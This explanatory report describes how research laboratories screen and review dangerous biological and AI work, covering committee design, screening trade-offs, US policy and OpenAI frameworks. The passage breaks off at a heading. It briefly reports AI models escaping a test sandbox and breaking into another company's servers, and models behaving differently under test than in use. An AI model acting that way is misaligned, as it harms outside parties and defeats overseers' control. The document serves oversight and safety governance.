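# How Research Laboratories Review Dangerous Work: Screening, Ethics Committees and the Decision to Proceed

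## What counts as dangerous research, and why the laboratory has to judge it

Research is dangerous if it could cause serious harm to people outside the project, through accident, misuse or loss of control. Most of it has a good purpose. A virologist who alters a pathogen usually wants a better vaccine, and an engineer who trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model to break into computers usually wants to repair the weaknesses it finds. Biologists have put hazardous experiments before standing committees since the 1970s. AI companies began using comparable procedures much later, and some of their experiments can now affect people outside the company before any product goes on sale.

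Dangerous research overlaps with dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but has results that could also do harm. Definitions of dual use vary by field. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, quotes an older US policy for the life sciences, which covers knowledge or products that someone could misapply directly, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. For language technology, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, define dual use as the malicious reuse of research artefacts developed without harmful intent. They exclude unintended side effects, such as the different treatment of men and women in machine translation, and tools whose main use is harmful. Both definitions require someone to misuse the work, so a laboratory that screens only for dual use will miss accidents,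 such as a deadly germ leaking from the laboratory.

### Three routes to harm

In an accident, the research itself causes the harm. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, describes a volunteer who catches an infection as part of a study and passes it to a relative at home. The equivalent in AI research is a loss of control. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

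The second route is misuse of what the research produces. A microbe made resistant to a common drug is dangerous if stolen, whatever the scientist intended. OpenAI's model Astra is an example from AI. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that the company placed at its "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. (A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards become obligatory.) OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* acknowledges that a model that helps defenders find weak points in software could also help an attacker exploit them.

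Research findings can enable harm even if no physical material leaves the laboratory. A paper that explains which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine is useful both to vaccine designers and to someone who wants to use the virus to cause harm. In AI, anyone who reads a description of a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards learns how to do it. A risk that arises from the spread of true information is usually called an information hazard.

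It is useful to distinguish these routes because they call for different safeguards. Containment, meaning technical limits on what a model or organism under study can reach, guards against accidents but does not stop anyone from using a published method. Restricting who may use a model reduces its misuse, but only as long as nobody else can build the same thing from the paper. The routes also differ in how far a laboratory can undo a mistake. It can halt an experiment and may be able to withdraw a product, but it cannot withdraw a fact that people have read. One project can carry all three risks, and approving it on one does not mean the others are acceptable.

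### How a frontier model is made, and when it can do harm

Unlike most products, frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) can endanger the public before they ship, because of how laboratories make them.

The first large stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or operating a computer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. By this point the model is taking actions, often with real software tools, and it may earn rewards in ways nobody intended. The laboratory's own staff and systems then use the model internally before it is released to customers, which is the last stage.

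OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes the main protection for each of three phases. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it focuses on misuse and misbehaviour at scale. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, points out that risk rises during internal deployment because employees can give an unreleased model access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure.

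OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. If the company had relied on those tests alone, it would have learned of the failures later, with more people exposed.

Training needs attention too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step in reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue a run. By September 2026 the company had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case,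 which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. OpenAI presents this as an aspiration and doubts that an AI safety case can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

### What the existing committees cover

Many institutions already have people whose job is to review research, but they mostly have no authority to review AI projects for danger.

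The most familiar body is the institutional review board, a committee that protects the human subjects of research. Jordan counted 11,913 of them on the US register in September 2019. A US board has at least five members, including one from outside the institution. It checks that risks to subjects are as low as possible and reasonable for the expected benefit, and that subjects give informed consent. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US health department's copy of the federal rule, defines a human subject as a living individual from whom an investigator gets information or biological samples by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. The rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A privately funded company that trains a model on computer code can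 fall outside the rule, both because the work involves no human subjects and because no federal agency conducts, supports or regulates it.

Even when a board reviews a project, under the rule its members should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This excludes most of the third route to harm. SACHRP still wanted boards to consider harm to people other than the subjects, and the Tuskegee study was a strong precedent. In that study, US government doctors followed men with syphilis for 40 years. From 1975 the government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result. But the committee recommended that boards consider such harm only when it is direct and immediate. In one of its examples, researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. A board should consider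 the stigma that the study could bring on such families, but not whether the results might lead a government to put them under surveillance, because that depends on a chain of later decisions by other people.

Excluding remote consequences is sensible for the boards' original purpose, since a board that had to forecast every political use of a psychology paper would never approve one. But it also excludes much of what makes dual-use research dangerous, because misuse by a stranger always depends on someone else's later decision. SACHRP also acknowledges that the boards do not review research on data that identify nobody, though the conclusions may hurt whole groups. The committee leaves that harm to the conscience of sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

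Institutional biosafety committees come closer to what dangerous research requires. They review work with hazardous biological material, and part of their job is to protect the public and the environment. Jordan describes how they sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups and match the scrutiny to the group. Under the US guidelines she summarises, researchers need only notify the committee when they begin some experiments with genetically altered mice. To give a microbe a drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control, they need approval from both the committee and the director of the National Institutes of Health. At least two committee members must come from outside the institution. Only work with a biological agent triggers this review, though, so a computer model alone would not.

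That leaves the corporate ethics board, which a company appoints to advise on, or sometimes decide, ethical questions about its research and products. It could cover everything, but the company chooses the members, writes the remit and can dissolve the board, and some well-known boards have failed. Company research does not fit easily even into ordinary human-subjects review. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to examine the proceedings of two large AI conferences from 2021 to 2023. About 26% of the papers that collected data from people reported an independent ethical review, with 54% at one conference and 10% at the other. Some papers may not have mentioned a review that took place, so the true figures may be higher.

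Suppose a company trains a model on public code to find security flaws. The project involves no human subjects or microbes and uses no outside funding, so neither a review board nor a biosafety committee has a reason to examine it. If the company has an ethics board, that board sees the project only if company rules or managers send it there. The project may well go ahead without any review, although the model could do more damage than most of what biosafety committees examine.

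Individual researchers do not reliably fill the gap. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology in spring 2022. Of the respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% often or always thought about it. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse, and 37.5% felt positive about the support from their institution. The percentages are rough, because only 48 people completed the questionnaire, almost all in Europe and North America, and they answered before the current generation of models. The difference between concern and action is harder to dismiss, since people who finish a survey on misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

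Jordan proposed a dedicated AI research review committee in 2019, modeled most closely on the biosafety committee. It would judge the risk of harm from specific projects, not the overall value of AI. The term "review committee" below means any internal body that reviews dangerous research, whatever its name.

### Why the laboratory judges first

Somebody has to notice that a project is dangerous before anybody can review it, and at first only the laboratory knows the project exists. This matters more in AI than in most fields because so much happens before release. One of the two models in the July 2026 test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No customer or regulator could have tried it beforehand.

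The laboratory can also change the plan at the design stage, when changes take less work. Swapping a dangerous organism for a harmless relative, or disconnecting a test environment from the internet, may take a few days at that point. OpenAI had to rebuild its internal research systems after the July incident, according to IT之家. But people can often identify a potential harm more clearly once the artefact exists, as Kaffee and colleagues point out. A laboratory therefore needs both an early review, while the plan is easy to change, and a later one to catch harms the first may have missed.

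Law also comes after the dangerous work has begun. The Tuskegee study ran for four decades, and US agencies adopted their common rule on human subjects only in 1991. Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. They called a voluntary moratorium on their own experiments and met at Asilomar in 1975, which led to biosafety committees. In AI, the law so far seems to be following events, as it did with Tuskegee. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News reports that he relied on public nuisance and the state's law against unfair competition, neither of which gives an engineer advance guidance on how to isolate a test. Bonta puts the responsibility for safe development on the companies, while OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges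 governments to set safety and security requirements.

A laboratory that reviews its own project has a conflict of interest, because researchers want results and companies want revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California took in $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, by an August count, and that half of it was linked to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Attorney General Bonta alleges, but has not proved, that the July attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants a court to make the company give up any profits from the practices in question. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory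 has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since.

The objection is right about the incentive, even without the lawsuit as evidence. OpenAI's pause of the long-task model in July shows that a company can stop work even when stopping is somewhat against its interests, but that account comes from the company, which stopped after the failures had appeared. The laboratory still has to judge first, because an outside body cannot examine a project it has never heard of. The objection is better read as a reason why the laboratory's judgement should never be the only one. The older committees are based on that idea. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research on people, requires a committee independent of the researcher and the sponsor, and the US rules exclude members with a conflict of interest. But independence is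 a matter of degree. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state suing OpenAI owes part of its budget surplus to the AI boom.

### The order of the task

For a laboratory that accepts the duty, the work falls into a sequence.

1. Screen. A quick first check of every project decides which ones need a full review. The check has to cover all three routes to harm, including for projects that no existing committee would see.
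2. Review. A review committee examines the selected projects, with access to the plans and to people who understand them.
3. Decide. Someone with authority approves the project, changes it, postpones it or refuses it. The decision needs a review gate, a point that the project may not pass until a review has approved it. Without one, the committee only gives advice.
4. Contain. Approved work proceeds within technical limits, and somebody has the means and the authority to stop it.
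5. Publish. The laboratory chooses what to release, to whom and in how much detail, since a project that ran without accident can still produce an information hazard.
6. Be checked. Staff and outsiders test whether the laboratory did what it said. The closest form of outside check is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company close to that of an employee.

Most projects go through these steps more than once. A model can gain an ability partway through training that nobody foresaw at the screening, and the laboratory then has to pause training and return the project to the first step.

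## Recognising dangerous research before and during a project

People who screen projects usually have only a short proposal to go on, and they can screen it in two ways. Screening by list means checking the project against a list of named items, such as particular viruses, toxins and experiments or, in AI, kinds of training data. Screening by consequence means judging what the finished work would let someone do, regardless of what went into it.

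A list of dangerous microbes and toxins is easy to apply. Two people who check the same proposal against it will nearly always agree, and neither has to be an expert on weapons or epidemics. But somebody must think of a danger before it can go on the list. A harmless microbe that a team plans to make infectious will not appear on a list of infectious microbes, and neither will an organism that nobody has built yet. Lists also flag a lot of harmless work, such as a study that uses a trace of a listed toxin to test a detector.

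Screening by consequence can catch the new organism, but it depends on someone having the knowledge and imagination to forecast what the organism would do. Broad wording makes this harder. Virologists often adapt human viruses to grow in mice so that they can test vaccines. This changes the viruses' range of hosts, which sounds alarming on a form. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that "gain of function", a common name for research that gives a pathogen new abilities, includes much work that is not high risk.

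Listing whole fields of research as dangerous does not reliably identify dangerous projects either. Kaffee and colleagues asked language-technology researchers to rate how vulnerable their tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. The averages ran from 2.7 for text mining and information retrieval to 4.3 for applications, but the harms varied so much between tasks in the same field that a field's average is a poor guide to the risk of any one project.

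### The US policy of 2024

US policy on hazardous biology has moved, messily, from relying on lists towards considering the possible consequences of research. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced three older policies. The government issued it on 6 May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered federally funded research on biological agents and toxins in two categories.

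- **Category 1** worked largely by list. It covered agents and toxins within a defined scope, together with a set of experimental outcomes and a risk assessment.
- **Category 2** covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Here the starting organism mattered less. Research with any pathogen fell into the category if people could reasonably anticipate that it would create, use or transfer such an enhanced pathogen, even from one with no pandemic potential of its own.

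The policy divided the work of finding such projects among investigators, their institutions and the funding agencies, with the emphasis on institutions. They had to keep looking throughout the project, because biological research can produce unexpected results. The government offered only voluntary guidance for purely computational research.

Other US rules applied under different conditions. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes overlapping rules. Some apply only to select agents (pathogens and toxins on a federal list), and some only to federally funded research. A privately funded team that alters an unlisted organism could fall outside both kinds.

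### What changed in May 2025, and what applies in late 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order required officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

Institutions had already written procedures for the old rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its notice on how to carry out those rules, and by 9 May no other agency had explained how it would apply the order. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety practitioners' views of the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced "and then quickly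 rescinded".

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. As Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains, it drops the limited list of pathogens and looks at the potential consequences of the research. A project with any biological agent can count as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

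1. making the agent more harmful
2. defeating immunity or a vaccine
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Besides having one of these outcomes, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that stops a health system from working properly. An information hazard can count too. This test should exclude most mouse-adapted viruses. The first outcome also covers mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, so a list of known pathogens would not include them.

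Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the full definition. They may fund "potential" cases, but only after an independent federal body has reviewed the project to make sure it stays outside the definition. An outcome counts as potential if scientists with relevant expertise would give it a non-trivial likelihood. It does not count if they would call it technically possible but highly unlikely.

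Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the investigator and a review body at the institution (whose membership the next section covers) analyse the risks and benefits. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency then checks for dangerous work that the investigator failed to flag. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must also screen their privately funded projects in the field, while those that receive none are strongly encouraged, but not required, to do the same.

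Under the 2024 policy, flagging a project led to oversight meant to preserve the benefits of the research. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, it can rule out federal funding altogether, which gives an investigator in doubt a reason to answer no. To counter this, the government can bar anyone who gives a deliberately false answer from receiving federal life-sciences funds for up to five years, and the federal review body may audit up to 25% of all negative answers each year.

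Specialists disagree about whether this makes anyone safer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wrote in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the 2025 order takes some promising steps against misuse but threatens research that the country needs to prepare for pandemics. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports the same worry about the July policy among infectious-disease and biosafety experts. The objection is mainly to the ban. A laboratory could use the seven outcomes as screening questions and still let its review committee approve some of the projects they flag.

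In late 2026 the new policy is in force, but much of what is needed to carry it out is not yet in place. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, uses the shorter period and keeps all research already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. On 24 November, a week after the earlier deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance.

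### NTI's questions for funders

NTI worked with outside experts to develop a shorter screen, *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, for organisations that fund biological research. Funders apply it only to proposals they have already shortlisted on scientific merit. This saves effort, but by then the funder has a reason to want the project.

The screen starts by asking whether the research is entirely computational, with no laboratory work. If there is laboratory work, the funder checks for any of three things:

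- a pathogen with known epidemic or pandemic risk
- a modification that people can reasonably expect to produce an agent capable of large-scale harm
- an agent whose ability to spread or cause severe harm nobody knows.

If none of the screening criteria applies, the proposal goes through the ordinary safety and ethics checks. If any does, the proposal gets a detailed assessment, for which the funder may need more information from the researchers. The assessment covers how much harm the work could do, how likely that harm is, and whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. The funder should also require a plan to pause work and report any unexpected finding that could have serious consequences.

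The three questions combine the two ways of screening. The pathogen question is based on a list, which NTI describes as non-exhaustive, and the modification question is based on consequences. On most forms, a researcher who does not know what an organism can do could honestly tick "no known risk". The question about unknown agents addresses this weakness, which both methods share, by making that lack of knowledge a reason to look harder.

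NTI's guidelines for entirely computational research are still under development, so funders reviewing such work do not answer the three questions. NTI tells them to use whatever other guidelines they have. It also excludes proposals that use AI to design biological systems that could lead to a physical product, and says a separate framework is on its way.

The US government has left a similar gap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Until then, an interagency group is to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap. There is a case for drawing the line there, since a design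 alone cannot infect anyone and a ban on modelling would stop a great deal of useful medical research. But the design can be an information hazard as soon as it exists, because someone other than the original team can use it to make the agent. The gap is larger for an AI laboratory, because nearly all its work is computational.

### OpenAI's five criteria

AI companies have begun to write tests of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company chooses which abilities of its models to track most closely. An ability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

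- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** The company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
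- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The fixed baseline in the "net new" test is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with the best one already on the market, every small step would look harmless, however large the total change.

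These criteria are meant for choosing subjects for continuing attention, and they work poorly as a screen for single projects. An ability has to meet all five, so they exclude a danger that nobody can yet measure, however serious it is. OpenAI partly deals with this through a second tier of "research categories", which includes a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction and its tendency to perform differently in tests than in real use. The criteria can also exclude slow harms and accidents that are serious but smaller. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so a project that risked only a repeat of it would fall far below the bar for severity, but a laboratory would still want to review the project.

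The five criteria come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still using the framework's "Critical" level in September 2026, when it placed its model Astra there, but the criteria may have changed by then. A laboratory that wants to copy them should first check for a later version.

### Triggers for AI projects

A laboratory can compile its own list of trigger questions from these documents and the incidents of 2026. A project would go to review if the answer to any of these questions was yes.

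1. Does the training data cover how to make biological or chemical weapons, or how to attack computer systems? Hazardous data is the closest thing in AI to a listed pathogen.
2. Does the project remove or weaken a model's safeguards, or teach a model to get round them? Testers often have good reasons to do this, much as biologists have good reasons to study drug resistance.
3. Can the model act on live systems, such as the internet, the company's own code or laboratory equipment? In OpenAI's framework, one of the highest biological danger levels is a model that can use connected equipment to make a biological threat without human help.
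4. Will the model help to design, train or test a stronger model?
5. Will it work for long periods without a person directing it?
6. Is there evidence that it behaves differently when it is under test? If so, reassuring test results count for less.
7. Does anyone plan to make something dangerous that the model has designed? At that point the U.S. Government's 2026 policy can apply to federally funded biology.
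8. Is the team unable to say what the finished model will be able to do? This adapts the question about unknown agents from NTI.

Applied literally, the list would flag far too many projects. At a company whose engineers use AI to write code, a large share of projects involve live systems, and many help to build the next model. The seven outcomes in US policy are also too broad on their own, so the policy adds a test of how serious the consequences could be. The same approach would work here. Access to live systems could trigger a review only if the model can change something outside the project without a person's approval. Help with building a stronger model could trigger one only if the new model is near the frontier. The questions on data and safeguards can stay broad because they apply to fewer projects.

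### Why one screen is not enough

Urbina and colleagues, who worked in AI drug discovery, published a short account in 2022 of how they came to see that their own work could be misused. They had used their software for years to look for medicines, and had not considered its misuse until the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited their company to speak about it. They had associated security concerns with people who handle pathogens or toxic chemicals, while their own work was mostly on computers. When they tested whether the software could be misused, they found that it could propose toxic molecules as well as avoid them, as it was built to do.

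Almost any list-based screen would have passed that project at the start, because it had a medical purpose, used no listed organism and took place on computers. A question about consequences might have caught it, but only if somebody had thought to ask how the software would behave with the opposite aim. The danger became visible, without any change to the project, when someone from outside the field asked a new question. A laboratory can arrange for similar outside questioning by having a person from another team repeat the screen.

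Projects also change, for instance when a team connects a model to new tools. Outside conditions can change too, and a pathogen becomes more dangerous to work with if immunity in the population has fallen. For this reason, the U.S. Government's 2026 policy requires investigators to evaluate their research continuously. If federally funded work may now meet the full definition of dangerous research, they must stop the work immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

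Researchers left to themselves tend to think about misuse before and after the experiment. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, they did so mostly while choosing an idea and while writing the paper, and less after submitting it. Of the respondents, 22.7% tried to prevent misuse by picking tasks they thought were safe, which relies entirely on a judgement made before the work begins. None described a method for telling a safe task from a dangerous one.

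A laboratory should therefore tie repeat screening to events as well as to the calendar. Reasonable events include new training data, new tools or permissions, the removal of a safeguard, an unexpected result, a change of aim or partner, and a plan to publish or release. An annual check alone suits a long study of one virus. An AI model can go from first training run to customers in less than a year. (The checks for each stage of training come later, with capability thresholds.)

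### What a stricter screen costs

A hypothetical laboratory receives 400 proposals a year, eight of them (2%) dangerous. Its screen catches 90% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 10% of the other 392. On average, the screen sends about 46 proposals a year to review (7.2 dangerous and 39.2 harmless) and misses about one dangerous project.

About five in six flagged projects are harmless, even though the screen is right nine times out of ten, because harmless proposals are far more common than dangerous ones. A review committee that keeps clearing flagged projects may start to assume that the next one is harmless too.

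The laboratory could loosen or tighten the screen. The table assumes plausible error rates for each version of the screen and 20 hours of staff time per review.

| Screen | Dangerous projects caught | Harmless projects flagged | Sent to review | Dangerous projects missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 70% | 3% | 17 | 2.4 | 350 |
| As above | 90% | 10% | 46 | 0.8 | 930 |
| Stricter | 98% | 30% | 125 | 0.2 | 2,500 |

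Moving from the looser screen to the middle one adds 29 reviews a year and catches 1.6 more dangerous projects, or about 18 extra reviews for each project caught. Moving from the middle screen to the strictest adds 79 more reviews and catches only 0.6 more projects, or about 120 reviews for each. Those 120 reviews take about 2,500 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year, which could still be worthwhile if a missed project might start an epidemic. It would not be worthwhile if the worst likely outcome were a damaged server, or if having 125 proposals to review made the committee read each one less carefully. A short conversation with the researchers before a full review could remove many of the false alarms in much less time.

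A stricter first screen cannot catch projects that become dangerous later. If 1% of the 392 harmless proposals become dangerous after work begins, that adds about four dangerous projects a year, more than even the looser screen misses at the start. A laboratory with a moderate screen and spare time would probably do better to repeat the screen during projects than to make it stricter.

All of this depends on error rates that a real laboratory does not know. It can count false alarms, because the committee sees them, but a missed project looks like any other approved project until something goes wrong. Audits reveal missed projects slowly. US policy limits audits of negative answers to a quarter of them. At that limit, the laboratory would re-examine 88 of the 354 proposals that passed each year and find a missed one about once every five years. It could learn faster by mixing a few invented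 dangerous proposals in with the real ones each year and counting how many the screen catches.

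## Setting up an internal review committee

Before its first difficult case, a laboratory should decide who will review projects flagged in screening. Otherwise, people who already want a project to go ahead will be tempted to pick reviewers who agree with them.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) divide the task into five choices: the committee's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They define an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which includes a review committee for dangerous research. They reasoned from the few boards that existed by 2023 and did not measure which designs reduce risk. Jordan's 2019 proposal addresses several of these choices in more detail.

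### Responsibilities

A committee can advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. One committee can do several of these.

A committee that advises directors has the widest reach, because it can consider the research agenda, business partnerships and the choice of investors. Its advice has little force, however, because directors who care mainly about profit can ignore it. A committee that oversees releases has a narrower role, but it reviews decisions that somebody is about to make. For dangerous research, this oversight has to begin when the project starts.

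Jordan would have the committee review only the risks of specific projects and sort the projects into four groups, following the biosafety model. The lowest group contains work that threatens nobody's welfare or capacity to make decisions, such as software that adjusts a game to the player's skill. Jordan wants firm categories because vague ones have led human-subjects boards to make very different demands of researchers. The drawback is that the committee will never consider whether the laboratory's whole agenda is too dangerous, so the directors must still decide that.

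A committee can also make a laboratory less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams that rely on it may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. This is worst when the committee has time only for a quick check. An early sign is that proposals arrive with two lines on risk, leaving the committee to do the first analysis. The research team should write that analysis, and the committee should send it back if it isn't thorough enough.

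### Legal structure

An external committee is a separate legal entity that works for the company under a contract. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, is the most elaborate example. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the board's members. This structure makes members more independent and lets a contract bind Meta to their decisions. An external committee can also serve several companies and build up expertise. But few companies want to give up that much control, and outsiders take longer to learn what is happening inside the company.

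The members of an internal committee are employees, so they know whom to ask and how the company works in practice, which matters when the evidence is an unreleased model. But they also find it harder to argue against their managers, and senior management can disband the committee at any time.

People outside a company may not be able to tell whether an internal body still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that it had done so in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

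Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal committee's decisions legally binding. Universities make the decisions of their internal review boards binding with outside help. Jordan points out that a researcher who skips review risks a misconduct charge and the retraction of published papers. She wants AI committees to have similar backing. Each institution would formally assure the government that it follows the rules, a public database would list projects, and a federal committee would handle the riskiest cases.

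The precedent for Jordan's proposed federal committee was a 15-member panel at the National Institutes of Health that had held public hearings on contentious genetic experiments. That precedent was already weakening when she published her proposal, because the agency had turned the panel into a forum for broader discussion six months earlier, in April 2019.

An external committee that learns about projects from the news is too far from the work, which is a sign that its structure was a poor choice. Another sign is an internal committee that has never refused or delayed a project, because its members may feel unable to.

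### Members

Most of the boards Schuett and colleagues counted had between 10 and 20 members, though Meta's had 22 and Google's had eight. US biosafety committees need at least five members. A large committee can handle more cases and bring in more kinds of knowledge. A small one reaches agreement more easily, but a single member with a conflict of interest has more influence on it.

Together, the committee's members need technical, legal and ethical knowledge. Jordan points to animal research, where committees protected animals better as their veterinarians gained power. She wants people with deep knowledge of AI systems to have a seat on the committee and real influence over its decisions.

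The first appointments matter most. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate formation committee should often make them, and that the review committee should then choose its own later members so that the company cannot gradually change the committee's direction. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The company should be able to remove a member only for a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision.

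A committee for dangerous research needs both a community representative and a specialist from outside the laboratory. The community representative, like the outside member of a US human-subjects board, can ask why the public should accept a risk at all, but may not notice a flaw in a plan to isolate a model from the internet. An outside specialist can find the flaw, but often comes from the same small profession as the researchers.

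Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in a company than in a university. Committees usually require members with a stake in a project to abstain. But AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so nearly every employee gains if a profitable project goes ahead, and applying the rule strictly would leave an internal committee with nobody to vote. The company can instead exclude people who work on the project or whose bonus depends on it, and include outside members to offset the financial interest that employees share.

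Outside members of a review committee can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and he also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. Because of this conflict, he will take no part in any of the government's model evaluations or in its work on OpenAI. The government therefore loses a leading specialist's help with the evaluations. Such losses will be common while few people have the right knowledge.

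**Pay** can create a conflict of interest or prevent one. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 a year for two official meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure salaries for part-time work. Unpaid service suits only a committee with little to do, and it favours people whose employers give them the time. But a member who depends on the fee has a reason not to annoy the company. A fixed fee for the whole term, with no shares and no link to the outcome of reviews, reduces that pressure.

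Committee members need **security clearance** when the evidence is secret. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Members without clearance therefore cannot judge such a project on all the evidence. But a government decides who receives clearance, usually from among its own citizens, and members with clearance cannot explain the secret part of an argument to those without it.

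The committee can have two or three members with security clearance examine classified material and report their conclusion and any conditions to the full committee. The same panel could handle details that are unclassified but hazardous, such as the exact steps for making a pathogen spread more easily. The full committee would then have to trust the panel, so at least one panel member should come from outside the company.

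### Decisions, and who can overrule them

Voting rules can change a committee's decision. If a committee of ten decides by a majority of those present and seven attend, four votes are enough to approve a project. A stricter majority avoids this, but Schuett and colleagues warn that a committee that requires too large a majority may be unable to decide anything.

When a review committee needs a supermajority to act, dangerous research should wait until the committee approves it. On a nine-member committee that needs six votes to act, any four members can stop a project that requires approval. If projects instead proceed unless the committee objects, any four members can let one through, even when the other five think it reckless.

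Members will sometimes still disagree after a long discussion. A laboratory can let the majority decide, give the chair the final say, require unanimity or refer the case to someone more senior. A chair's decision is quick, but senior staff may never hear that half the committee opposed it. Referring a split case with both views in writing takes longer but gives the senior person much better information. Counting split cases is also useful, because a committee that never disagrees may not be reading the proposals.

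#### Advisory or binding power

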